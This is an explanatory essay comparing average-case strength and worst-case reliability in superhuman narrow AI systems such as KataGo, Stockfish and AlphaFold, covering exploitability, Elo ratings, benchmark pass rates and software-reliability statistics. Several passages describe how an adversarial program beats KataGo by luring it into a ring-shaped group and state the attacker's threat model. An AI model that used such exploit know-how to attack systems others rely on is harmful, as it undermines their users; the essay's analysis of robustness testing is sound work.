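# Average-case strength and worst-case reliability in superhuman narrow AI systems

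## Average and worst cases, and the systems in question

Some AI systems outperform every human at one task and still fail badly on particular inputs. One example is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than the best human professionals. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did this by leading KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and miss the threat to that group. The attacking program otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs, including novices, beat it.

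Both results hold for the same KataGo network. Its ordinary record reflects games against its usual opponents, while the attack shows how it performs against an opponent designed only to beat it. A good record alone therefore leaves open what evidence would justify relying on such a system for every input, including inputs chosen to make it fail.

The words "narrow" and "superhuman" have fairly settled meanings here. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, call a system narrow when it has a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and superhuman when it outperforms 100 percent of humans. Their examples of systems that are both include the game program AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Sources differ on Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Position* ranks it one level below superhuman, whereas Google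 DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as an early superhuman system. A more important gap is that the definition of superhuman does not specify the inputs on which a system must outperform humans.

### Two ways to score one system

Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for an input and $s(f,x)$ for how well the system does on that input, with higher scores better. An input may be a board position, a protein sequence or, in a game, a whole opponent. Average-case performance is the expected score when inputs come from some distribution $D$:

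$$A(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(f,x)\,]$$

In words, draw inputs the way $D$ draws them, score the system on each, and take the mean. Worst-case performance is the lowest score anywhere in a stated set $S$:

$$W(f) = \min_{x \in S} s(f,x)$$

The average is meaningful only once $D$ is specified, and the worst case only once $S$ is. KataGo's average against players on a public Go server is a different quantity from its average against other top programs. Likewise, the worst case over every opponent who has ever entered a tournament may look very good even when the worst case over every legal opponent is a loss.

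A high average rules out very low scores only on inputs that are common enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the average $A$ is 0.999. An input that turns up once in a hundred cases must then score at least 0.9, but one that turns up once in a thousand can score zero. In general, an input with probability $p$ must score at least $1-(1-A)/p$, so an input with probability $1-A$ or less can have any score. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, by the estimate that Wang and colleagues use, so almost every particular state is far too rare for the average to constrain its score. An opponent searching for failures also does not draw inputs from $D$.

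### Who picks the inputs

A threat model makes the vague set $S$ definite by specifying who chooses the inputs, what they know about the system and how much effort they can put in. In the threat model that Wang and colleagues adopt, the attacker plays as an ordinary player and can only place stones or pass. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but cannot read the network's weights, and KataGo does not change during the attack. Anyone who downloads a copy of an open-source program is in roughly this situation.

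Small changes to a threat model can make a result much less interesting. Lan and colleagues got KataGo, running on a small search budget, to play poorly by adding two extra moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker with that power has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. For other systems there may be no attacker. A biologist who submits a protein to AlphaFold usually wants a correct answer, so the threat there is an unusual protein.

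For games there is a standard measure of the worst case, exploitability. It compares what a perfectly prepared opponent can win from a fixed player with what that opponent could win from a perfect player. In the form that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is

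$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v^*$$

where $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the opponent's expected payoff from playing $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the opponent's payoff when both sides play perfectly. The strategy $\sigma$ that reaches the maximum is the best response.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a player can do well on average against some opponents and still be highly exploitable. Suppose a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks each throw at random with equal chances breaks even on average against any opponent, so $v^*$ is 0. A player who always throws rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round against a careless opponent who throws scissors 60 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly. But an opponent who notices the pattern can throw paper and win every round, so the exploitability of always throwing rock is 1 point per round, the highest possible.

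Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured both average and worst-case performance for 43 programs in matches of 1,000 rounds. One of the programs was that careless scissors player, but most of the others adapt to their opponents, and a program that always played rock lost an average of 610 points a match and all 1,000 to its worst opponent. Random play averaged zero. The best program, Greenberg, won an average of 288 points a match and lost fewer than 4 to its worst opponent. So a player can do well on both measures, at least against these 43 programs.

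When Lanctot and colleagues trained new attackers against each program separately, the average loss to the most damaging attacker rose from 316 points to 420. The loss to a true best response would be at least as large. Searching for attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the same is true of testing a larger system, whether or not the testers find a failure.

In chess and Go, no one can compute the best response exactly, and exploitability is also a crude measure there. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess player with one hidden losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues reason similarly that perfect play in Go is out of reach, so KataGo must have weaknesses,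 and the open question is how much effort it takes to reach them. They also want to exclude attackers that are simply better at Go, so they test whether the attacker beats KataGo but loses to an amateur whom KataGo beats.

### How the Go and chess programs work

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi using one learning method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks at a glance. The value output is a single number estimating how the game will end from that position.

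The program then looks ahead. It grows a tree of possible continuations, and each step of the search starts at the current position, walks down through the tree, and adds one new position at the end. The network evaluates the new position, and the result enters the averages for every move along the path. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule for the walk. At each fork it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

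$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value found so far beneath the move, $P(c)$ is its policy probability, and $N(c)$ is how often the search has tried it. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. Each walk counts as one visit, also called a playout, so a program "at 4,096 visits" takes 4,096 walks before every move. It then normally plays the move with the most visits.

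Search corrects many of the network's mistakes but inherits some. Wu notes that if all moves had the same value, the search would visit them roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. A move with a policy probability of one in ten thousand would then get about one visit in ten thousand. If that move refutes everything else, the search may be slow to reach it.

Training needs no human games. The network starts with random weights and the program plays against itself, using search for both sides. After each game, training adjusts the network in two ways: the value output moves towards the actual result, and the policy output moves towards the distribution of visits that the search produced. In AlphaZero the quantity to minimise is

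$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with $z$ the result, $v$ the value output, $\pi$ the search's visit distribution, $p$ the policy output, and a last term that keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the network. KataGo's first main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

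This loop also fixes an input distribution, the positions that arise when the program plays itself. Easy exploits tend to disappear during training because the program comes across them. Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, as Wang and colleagues observe, but real training runs have no such guarantee.

The two leading chess engines differ mainly in how they search. Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method for chess, with a large network and the tree search described above. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best reply, works backwards from the ends of the lines it has examined, and drops a branch once it can prove that the branch will not affect the choice. In the 2017 match between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's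 80 thousand.

Stockfish also uses unproven shortcuts. The version that Silver and colleagues describe cut branches in most positions on the assumption that passing would be worse than any real move. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would rather not move, so the engine used simple rules to identify positions where zugzwang was unlikely. Such a shortcut can raise an engine's average strength and still be wrong in some positions.

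The two kinds of search also handle a bad evaluation differently. Alpha-beta search places "absolute trust in every static evaluation" (Butner, *A neural network-based chess engine capable of natural language commentary*), so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. Leela averages evaluations, which reduces the effect of a single error but also of a single evaluation that correctly detects a danger, until more visits confirm it.

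In 2017 Stockfish evaluated positions using handwritten features such as king safety and pawn structure. Its developers removed the last of that code in version 16.1, and the engine now relies on a small neural network that runs fast on an ordinary processor. For version 19, from September 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. Stockfish and Leela are therefore less independent than their different searches suggest, and their agreement about a position is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between unrelated engines would be.

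### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of the protein's function depends on that shape. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of residues.

AlphaFold 2 draws heavily on related sequences from other organisms. Two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, since a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, an essay by couteiral, treats the use of this signal as AlphaFold 2's fundamental breakthrough. The program lines up the related sequences, and its network, trained on experimentally determined structures, predicts the protein's shape from the pattern of joint changes. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool,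 2024) reports a finding by other researchers that AlphaFold can judge how well a sequence fits a given structure without this evolutionary information, but needs it, or a known structure as a template, to find the right structure. This is a reason to expect more trouble with proteins that have few known relatives.

AlphaFold gives a confidence score, the pLDDT, for every residue in a predicted structure. As Sarti and Cazals (2026) explain in *Fold or flop*, part of the network learned during training to predict each residue's LDDT, an older measure that compares the distances between atoms in a prediction with the same distances in a reference structure. The pLDDT runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 in many papers. A score of at least 0.9 counts as very high, at least 0.7 as high, at least 0.5 as low, and anything below 0.5 as very low. The score estimates only local accuracy, so two halves of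 a protein can each have excellent scores and still sit at the wrong angle to each other. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, estimates that kind of error.

The usual yardstick for comparing a predicted structure with a measured one is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. Lay one structure over the other as closely as possible, measure the distance $d_i$ between each pair of matching atoms, and compute

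$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}$$

RMSD is measured in ångströms, each a ten-billionth of a metre. Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite a median RMSD of 1.0 ångström between AlphaFold's predictions and measured structures in one benchmark, compared with 0.6 between two crystal forms of the same protein. RMSD is itself an average over the atoms in a single structure. If 390 of 400 atoms are in exactly the right place and the other ten are 5 ångströms off, the RMSD is only 0.79 ångströms, even though those ten atoms may line the pocket where a drug would bind.

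AlphaFold 2 leaves such partner molecules out. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, models proteins in combination with other molecules such as DNA and RNA, according to Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*. It also handles small molecules, the kind that make up most drugs. Programs of this type are called co-folding models. They must also place the partner molecule, and they may get its position wrong even when the protein's shape is correct.

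*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. This is a low bar, because scientists do not try to work out a structure from the sequence unaided. They measure it with X-rays or electron microscopes, and one structure may take months. The relevant standard is therefore the measured structure. Even that can be incomplete, because many proteins take several shapes, and AlphaFold tends to reduce them to a single dominant one, as ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) notes.

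The difference affects how people discover failures. When KataGo blunders and loses a large group, the loss shows in the final score. A wrong protein structure can look as plausible as a right one, sometimes with a high pLDDT, so the error may go unnoticed until someone tests the structure experimentally.

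## What win rates, ratings and benchmark scores measure

The usual evidence that a game program is superhuman is a record of wins. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call the Go program ELF OpenGo superhuman because it won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A win rate is an average-case score that counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, averaged over the mix of opponents the program happened to play. Stronger opponents would have produced a lower figure, so win rates from different events are hard to compare. Rating systems are meant to solve this problem.

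### The Elo formula

The best-known rating system is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a single number, the rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A has the rating $R_A$ and B has $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of one half. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or odds of ten to one. Turned round, the formula converts a win rate $p$ into a rating gap:

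$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

After each game, player A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is A's actual score, $E_A$ is A's expected score, and $K$ scales the change. Players who score higher than expected gain points until their expected and actual scores match on average.

The formula multiplies odds. If A beats B at ten to one and B beats C at ten to one, A should beat C at a hundred to one, even if A and C have never met. Ratings are useful because a few games against known players yield predictions against everybody. But this works only if strength can be measured on a single scale, so that anyone stronger than B has an even larger advantage over everyone weaker than B. Three players who always throw rock, paper and scissors respectively would end up with equal ratings, since each beats one of the others and loses to the other. The formula would then predict an even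 contest for every pairing, although the same player would win each time.

The formula also assumes that A's chance against B stays the same from one game to the next. That assumption also fails if an opponent studies A's losses and repeats what worked.

At the top of the scale, a program's rating depends on the very few games it loses. Each tenfold cut in the loss rate adds about 400 points, and a perfect record, such as ELF OpenGo's 20 wins, corresponds to an infinite rating gap, so a program's lead over its opponents can be determined only if it loses some games. Ratings reflect how often a program loses, but not whether its losses have anything in common.

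### Two engines that lose in different ways

Suppose two engines play many thousands of games against the same pool of equally strong opponents. Engine A wins 99.9 percent of them. It always loses to one line of play, which ordinary opponents find by chance once in a thousand games. Engine B wins 99 percent, and its losses are random, so no opponent can cause one on purpose.

Engine A's rating is $400\log_{10}(0.999/0.001)$, or about 1,200 points, above the pool, and Engine B's is $400\log_{10}(0.99/0.01)$, or about 800 points, above it. A rating list would therefore place A about 400 points ahead of B.

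Suppose an opponent learns A's losing line and can steer the game into it. That opponent beats A every time and still loses 99 percent of games to B, so B does better than A against it. If a fraction $q$ of opponents know the line and use it, A wins $0.999(1-q)$ of its games, even though the engine itself has not changed. A's average falls below B's 0.99 once $q$ exceeds 1/111, or about 0.9 percent.

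The example slightly overstates A's weakness, because it assumes the opponent can always force the line. An engine that varies its moves might avoid it in some games. But even if the line works only half the time, B is the better choice against anyone who knows it.

### An opponent that fits nowhere on the scale

Engine A's rating was accurate for the opponents it had met, but no single rating fits the results of the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo, which puts it $400\log_{10}(0.973/0.027)$, or about 620 points, above KataGo. If KataGo beats some amateur in 99.9 percent of games, a gap of another 1,200 points, the attacker should be more than 1,800 points above the amateur. It should then lose to the amateur about once in 36,000 games, but amateurs do beat it.

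A rating system will still give the attacker a rating. If KataGo's rating is fixed 1,200 points above the amateur's, and the attacker plays both equally often, winning 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo and none against the amateur, its rating settles about 680 points below KataGo's and 520 above the amateur's. That is where its predicted total score matches its actual total. At that rating, its expected score is 2 percent against KataGo and 95 percent against the amateur, nearly the opposite of its actual results.

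The attacker's rating also depends on how often it plays each opponent. If nine of every ten games were against KataGo, the rating would settle about 320 points above KataGo's, a swing of 1,000 points with no change in how anyone plays.

Ratings may predict results well among the programs that usually enter tournaments, all of which try to play good Go. That accuracy is only weak evidence that ratings would also predict results against a kind of opponent that never enters.

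### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Go has an older way to measure the difference in strength between two players. The weaker player takes black and places extra stones on the board before the game begins. The difference is measured by the number of extra stones at which both players win equally often.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승* (김, 2026) reports that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards.

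Reports differ on the size of the head start. 羊城晚报 values the two stones at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which relies on the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start. 김 reports that KataGo received 18.5 points as compensation, which would cancel the value of the stones and does not fit the other two accounts.

Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points, in 290 moves and nearly five hours (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the series on 21 July by taking the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves. Few people had expected him to win the series. 观察者网 cites the view in Korea that a single win would have been a success, since KataGo had decisively beaten professionals in earlier two-stone games.

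A match like this estimates KataGo's average-case lead over the best human under these time limits, when the human mostly tries to play well. The estimate is around two stones. If the head start is taken as 18.5 points, KataGo won back 14 of them in the second game and 7 in the third. Three games are very few, though. Even if KataGo had been a three-to-one favourite in every game, Shin would have won at least two of the three about one time in six.

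The win probabilities that accompanied the games are averages too. 김 writes that in both of the first two games, Shin's estimated chance of winning reached 99 percent before he lost the initiative, and he lost the first. Such estimates usually come from an engine's value output, which is trained on self-play. They predict how the game would end if engines played both sides from that position, so a human may well fail to win a position that an engine would win 99 times in 100.

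Shin adapted to KataGo by setting aside his usual style, avoiding complicated fights and concentrating on securing territory. Afterwards he said that always playing the best move could be a weakness, because KataGo does not take risks when it is behind. This fits how its search works. The search evaluates moves on the assumption of good replies, so it gives a low rating to a risky move that a human would answer wrongly but a strong program would not. Even with these changes, Shin was playing sound Go and needed the two-stone handicap to win.

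PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. By 천's account he was the first to do so in an official game, but others had already beaten it using the cyclic attack, which relies on a ring-shaped group. One of them, a Go expert who co-wrote Wang and colleagues' paper, won after giving a KataGo bot nine stones. Handicaps therefore don't measure a single kind of strength. If they did, KataGo would be about two stones stronger than Shin and at least nine stones weaker than the expert, which would make the expert some eleven stones stronger than Shin, the best player in the world.

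That sum mixes two versions of KataGo, different hardware and different time limits, so eleven stones is only a rough figure. The expert's bot was an older version on a public server, and the result does not show that the 2026 version would lose in the same way. But the older bot was top-ranked on that server, and nothing in its ordinary results suggested that it could lose with nine extra stones.

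### A pass rate for protein structures

A protein-structure predictor has no opponent, so developers score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. PoseBusters is a common benchmark for co-folding models, which also place a small molecule in the protein. The molecule's "pose" is its position, orientation and shape where it binds. AlphaFold 3 got the pose right in 80.5 percent of cases on the second version of PoseBusters, a result cited in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026).

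"Right" means within 2 ångströms. The evaluators lay the predicted protein over the measured one, compute the RMSD of the small molecule's atoms, and count the case as a pass if the result is at most 2 ångströms. With $n$ cases the score is

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } \mathrm{RMSD}_i \le 2\ \text{Å}}{n}$$

A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long, so a passing pose is typically off by little more than one bond length. But because RMSD averages over atoms, a pose also passes if three of a molecule's 30 atoms are off by 6 ångströms and the rest are exact. Those three atoms could be the group that a chemist plans to modify. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for this sort of reason, physics-based calculations of binding strength can fail on poses with an acceptable RMSD.

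A large deviation can also be less serious than it looks. In one of their cases, the predicted molecule was 9.74 ångströms off because it was turned by 180 degrees around its long axis. The binding calculations still worked well because the chemical changes under study were in a symmetrical middle part, which was in the right surroundings.

Counting only passes and failures also ignores how large each error is. A pose that is 2.1 ångströms off and one on the wrong side of the protein both score zero. When Zhang and colleagues tested Boltz-1x, an open-source co-folding model, the median error in the molecule's position was 3.45 ångströms, but the mean was 5.95 because a minority of predictions were very far off.

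The choice of cases may affect a pass rate more than anything else. Suppose a model passes 95 percent of cases involving familiar kinds of protein and 35 percent of the rest. It would score about 81 percent on a test set with 76 percent familiar cases, 65 percent on an even mixture, and 41 percent on a set with 10 percent familiar cases. All three scores are correct, and the people who assemble the test set determine which one is reported.

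Real results vary similarly. Zhang and colleagues tested Boltz-1x on 253 human G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of cell-membrane proteins that many drugs act on. The receptors came from families outside the model's training data. The model's top-ranked pose was right in only 37 percent of cases, even though the researchers allowed an error of 2.5 ångströms instead of 2. Boltz-1x is a different model from AlphaFold 3, so the test set may not explain all of the drop from AlphaFold 3's 80.5 percent. Three of the four researchers also work at Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend for correcting such predictions. Still, the result shows that a high score on one collection of proteins does not guarantee a high score on another.

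A benchmark score depends on the task as well as the test cases. When AlphaFold 3 was given the location of the binding pocket along with the other inputs, its pass rate on PoseBusters rose from 80.5 to 93.2 percent, so the number of failures fell by about two thirds. The higher figure applies to a team that already knows where its drug binds, and the lower one to a team searching for a new binding site.

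### Why a good average can go with a bad worst case

Sometimes the failure is rare, like engine A's losing line against ordinary opponents. The average is then an accurate guide, and the failure does little harm if it stays rare and a single loss is not a disaster. More tests of the same kind will eventually find it, though very rare failures take an impractical number of tests to find.

An opponent who deliberately steers the game into a line the system loses raises the probability of that line from one in a thousand to nearly one, even though the set of possible games hasn't changed. More games against ordinary opponents only measure the system's average performance against them more precisely, so finding the losing line requires searching for it directly.

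The inputs can also change after testing even when nobody is trying to make the system fail. A laboratory may check a structure predictor on well-studied proteins and then use it on a new family of receptors. The remedy is to test the system again on cases from the new use, which need not be designed to make it fail or even be unusual.

A small calculation shows how far the original test still helps. Suppose failures make up a fraction $F$ of the test distribution, and no input is more than $k$ times as likely in use as it was in testing. Each failing input can then contribute at most $k$ times as much as before, so

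$$\text{failure rate in use} \le kF$$

With a failure rate of 1 percent in testing and a $k$ of 5, the failure rate in use is at most 5 percent. A good average therefore gives some protection when the change is modest, but almost none against an opponent. Engine A fails in one game in a thousand, so with a $k$ of 1,000 the bound allows it to lose every game. No finite $k$ covers a kind of input that never occurred in the test distribution.

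### The argument that strength brings robustness

There is a serious argument that game programs should mostly avoid this problem. The photographs used to test an image classifier are not usually chosen to fool it, whereas every opponent in Go is trying to win. In self-play, that opponent is as strong as the program and improves with it. If the program can find a weakness in its own play, it will start to win games by exploiting it, and training will then correct the side that lost. On this view, a high average against such opponents is close to a worst-case test. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as a target partly for this reason, expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit.

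The mathematics behind the argument goes back to fictitious play, a procedure George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player plays the best response to the opponent's whole record of past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with rock will switch to paper, keep playing it until it is common enough in the record that scissors is the better response, then switch again, and so on. They never settle on one throw, but over time the share of each throw approaches a third. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these long-run averages converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

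Simpler self-play, which responds only to the latest version of the opponent, can get stuck in such a cycle forever. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), whom Wang and colleagues cite, offer a reply to this worry by comparing real games to a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the variety of strategies that beat each other in circles. It narrows towards the tip because middling players form many cycles, while among very strong players the better one nearly always wins. On this view, a strong enough program should escape the cycles, and a single rating should then describe it well.

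Fictitious play, the idealised version of this training, needs an exact best response at every step, but KataGo's training only adjusts a network towards the results of a limited search. The opponent in self-play uses the same network, so it tends to have the same weaknesses and seldom exploits them. A shared weakness may therefore never decide enough games for training to correct it.

The guarantee also applies to the average of all the strategies played so far, but developers normally release a single network from near the end of training. In rock-paper-scissors, the average strategy would mix the three throws equally, while a player who always repeated the last throw from training would lose every round to a prepared opponent.

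KataGo's first main run also covered only a tiny fraction of the positions possible in Go. Its 4.2 million games, at a couple of hundred moves each, contain fewer than a billion positions. The network has to generalise to nearly all the rest, and convergence in the limit does not guarantee how well it will do so after any given amount of training.

The claim that very strong players almost never beat each other in cycles has a different gap, because KataGo's attacker is not a very strong player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat it, so the cycle joins players at very different heights on the spinning top, and a narrow tip does not rule that out. The argument does give good reason to think that self-play has removed the weaknesses that strong, conventional play would expose. It does not cover opponents who play badly in general but well against one program, and tournaments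 and rating lists leave those opponents out too.

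## What failure-free tests and years of use can show

A long record without failures seems to be better evidence of reliability than a high average. If the trials are independent, we can calculate exactly how strong a claim of reliability the record supports.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, and the usual convention is to reject any $p$ that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

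$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 games without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. After only 20, the length of ELF OpenGo's winning run against professionals, it could be as high as 14 percent. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the figure usually quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

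The 5 percent is the chance that a test would show no failures if the true failure rate were at the limit. It is not the probability that the rate is above the limit, which also depends on what one believed about the rate before the test.

### When some trials fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval applies the same reasoning to a record of $k$ failures in $n$ trials. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ failures or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

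$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

Three failures in 1,000 games give an interval from 0.06 to 0.87 percent. With no failures in $n$ games, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about $3.7/n$, which is higher than $3/n$ because the interval allows only 2.5 percent for error on that side. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works for small samples and for rates near zero, though the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

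Wang and colleagues report intervals of this kind for their attacks on KataGo. When KataGo searched ten million visits a move, their attacker won 72 percent of 50 games, which gives an interval of roughly 58 to 84 percent. KataGo's developers trained a later network on some of the attack's positions. When that network searched 32 visits a move, the same attacker won none of 50 games, which gives an upper limit of about 7 percent. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and it won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 visits a move. The 7 percent limit was sound only for the attacker as it was before the further training.

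### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Aviation engineers ran into the cost of clean hours long before anyone attacked a Go program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out the problem in 1993 at NASA's Langley Research Center. Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If the software receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

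$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must have a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. One failure would also be too few for a good estimate of the failure probability.

Reliability growth models fit a trend to the history of bugs that developers have found and fixed, then extend it, but this approach can still require impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

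*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly over time. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so developers fix them first, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Self-play training probably follows a similar pattern.

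Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs over a million years of testing. A system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days.

A Go program comes close to this exception if each game counts as one input. At the pace of KataGo's first main training run, a failure-free run long enough to support a rate of one failure in a million games would take two weeks, and one in a billion would take 37 years. But testers also have to recognise failures. When KataGo plays itself, one side always loses, so a loss alone does not reveal a serious blunder. For AlphaFold, each trial needs a different structure that somebody has measured in a laboratory.

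### Even odds of another clean period

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect next. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief over possible failure rates) and updates it on the evidence. After $t_0$ hours without failure, their formula for the chance of lasting another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million.

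The result assumes a flat prior, on which every failure rate from zero upwards is equally plausible. This is a strange starting point. It gives as much weight to rates between one and two failures an hour as to all rates below one, so very reliable systems get almost no weight at all. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it "rather unrealistic" and go on to try a more flexible family of priors, with two adjustable numbers $a$ and $b$:

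$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

They then ask what prior belief would give even odds of running another million hours without failure after only 1,000 failure-free hours. One such prior has $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$. Under that prior, the chance of lasting a million hours was already 46 percent before the test began, so the 1,000 hours of testing added very little.

A strong belief therefore needs other support, and a developer's past record gives only a limited amount. If a method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and one starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92 percent after ten successes out of ten. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining this kind of evidence with failure-free testing would increase confidence only modestly.

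Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible, although the main doubt is then whether the test equipment reliably recognises failures. They also recommend separating evidence that software has no faults from evidence about how often it fails.

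This "probability of perfection" can support much stronger claims. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert's stated confidence in a claim, and the thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* applies conservative Bayesian reasoning to the chance that software is fault-free. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose an expert is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, and assign the other 10 percent to whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of failure on the next one is at most

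$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,\max_p\, p(1-p)^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

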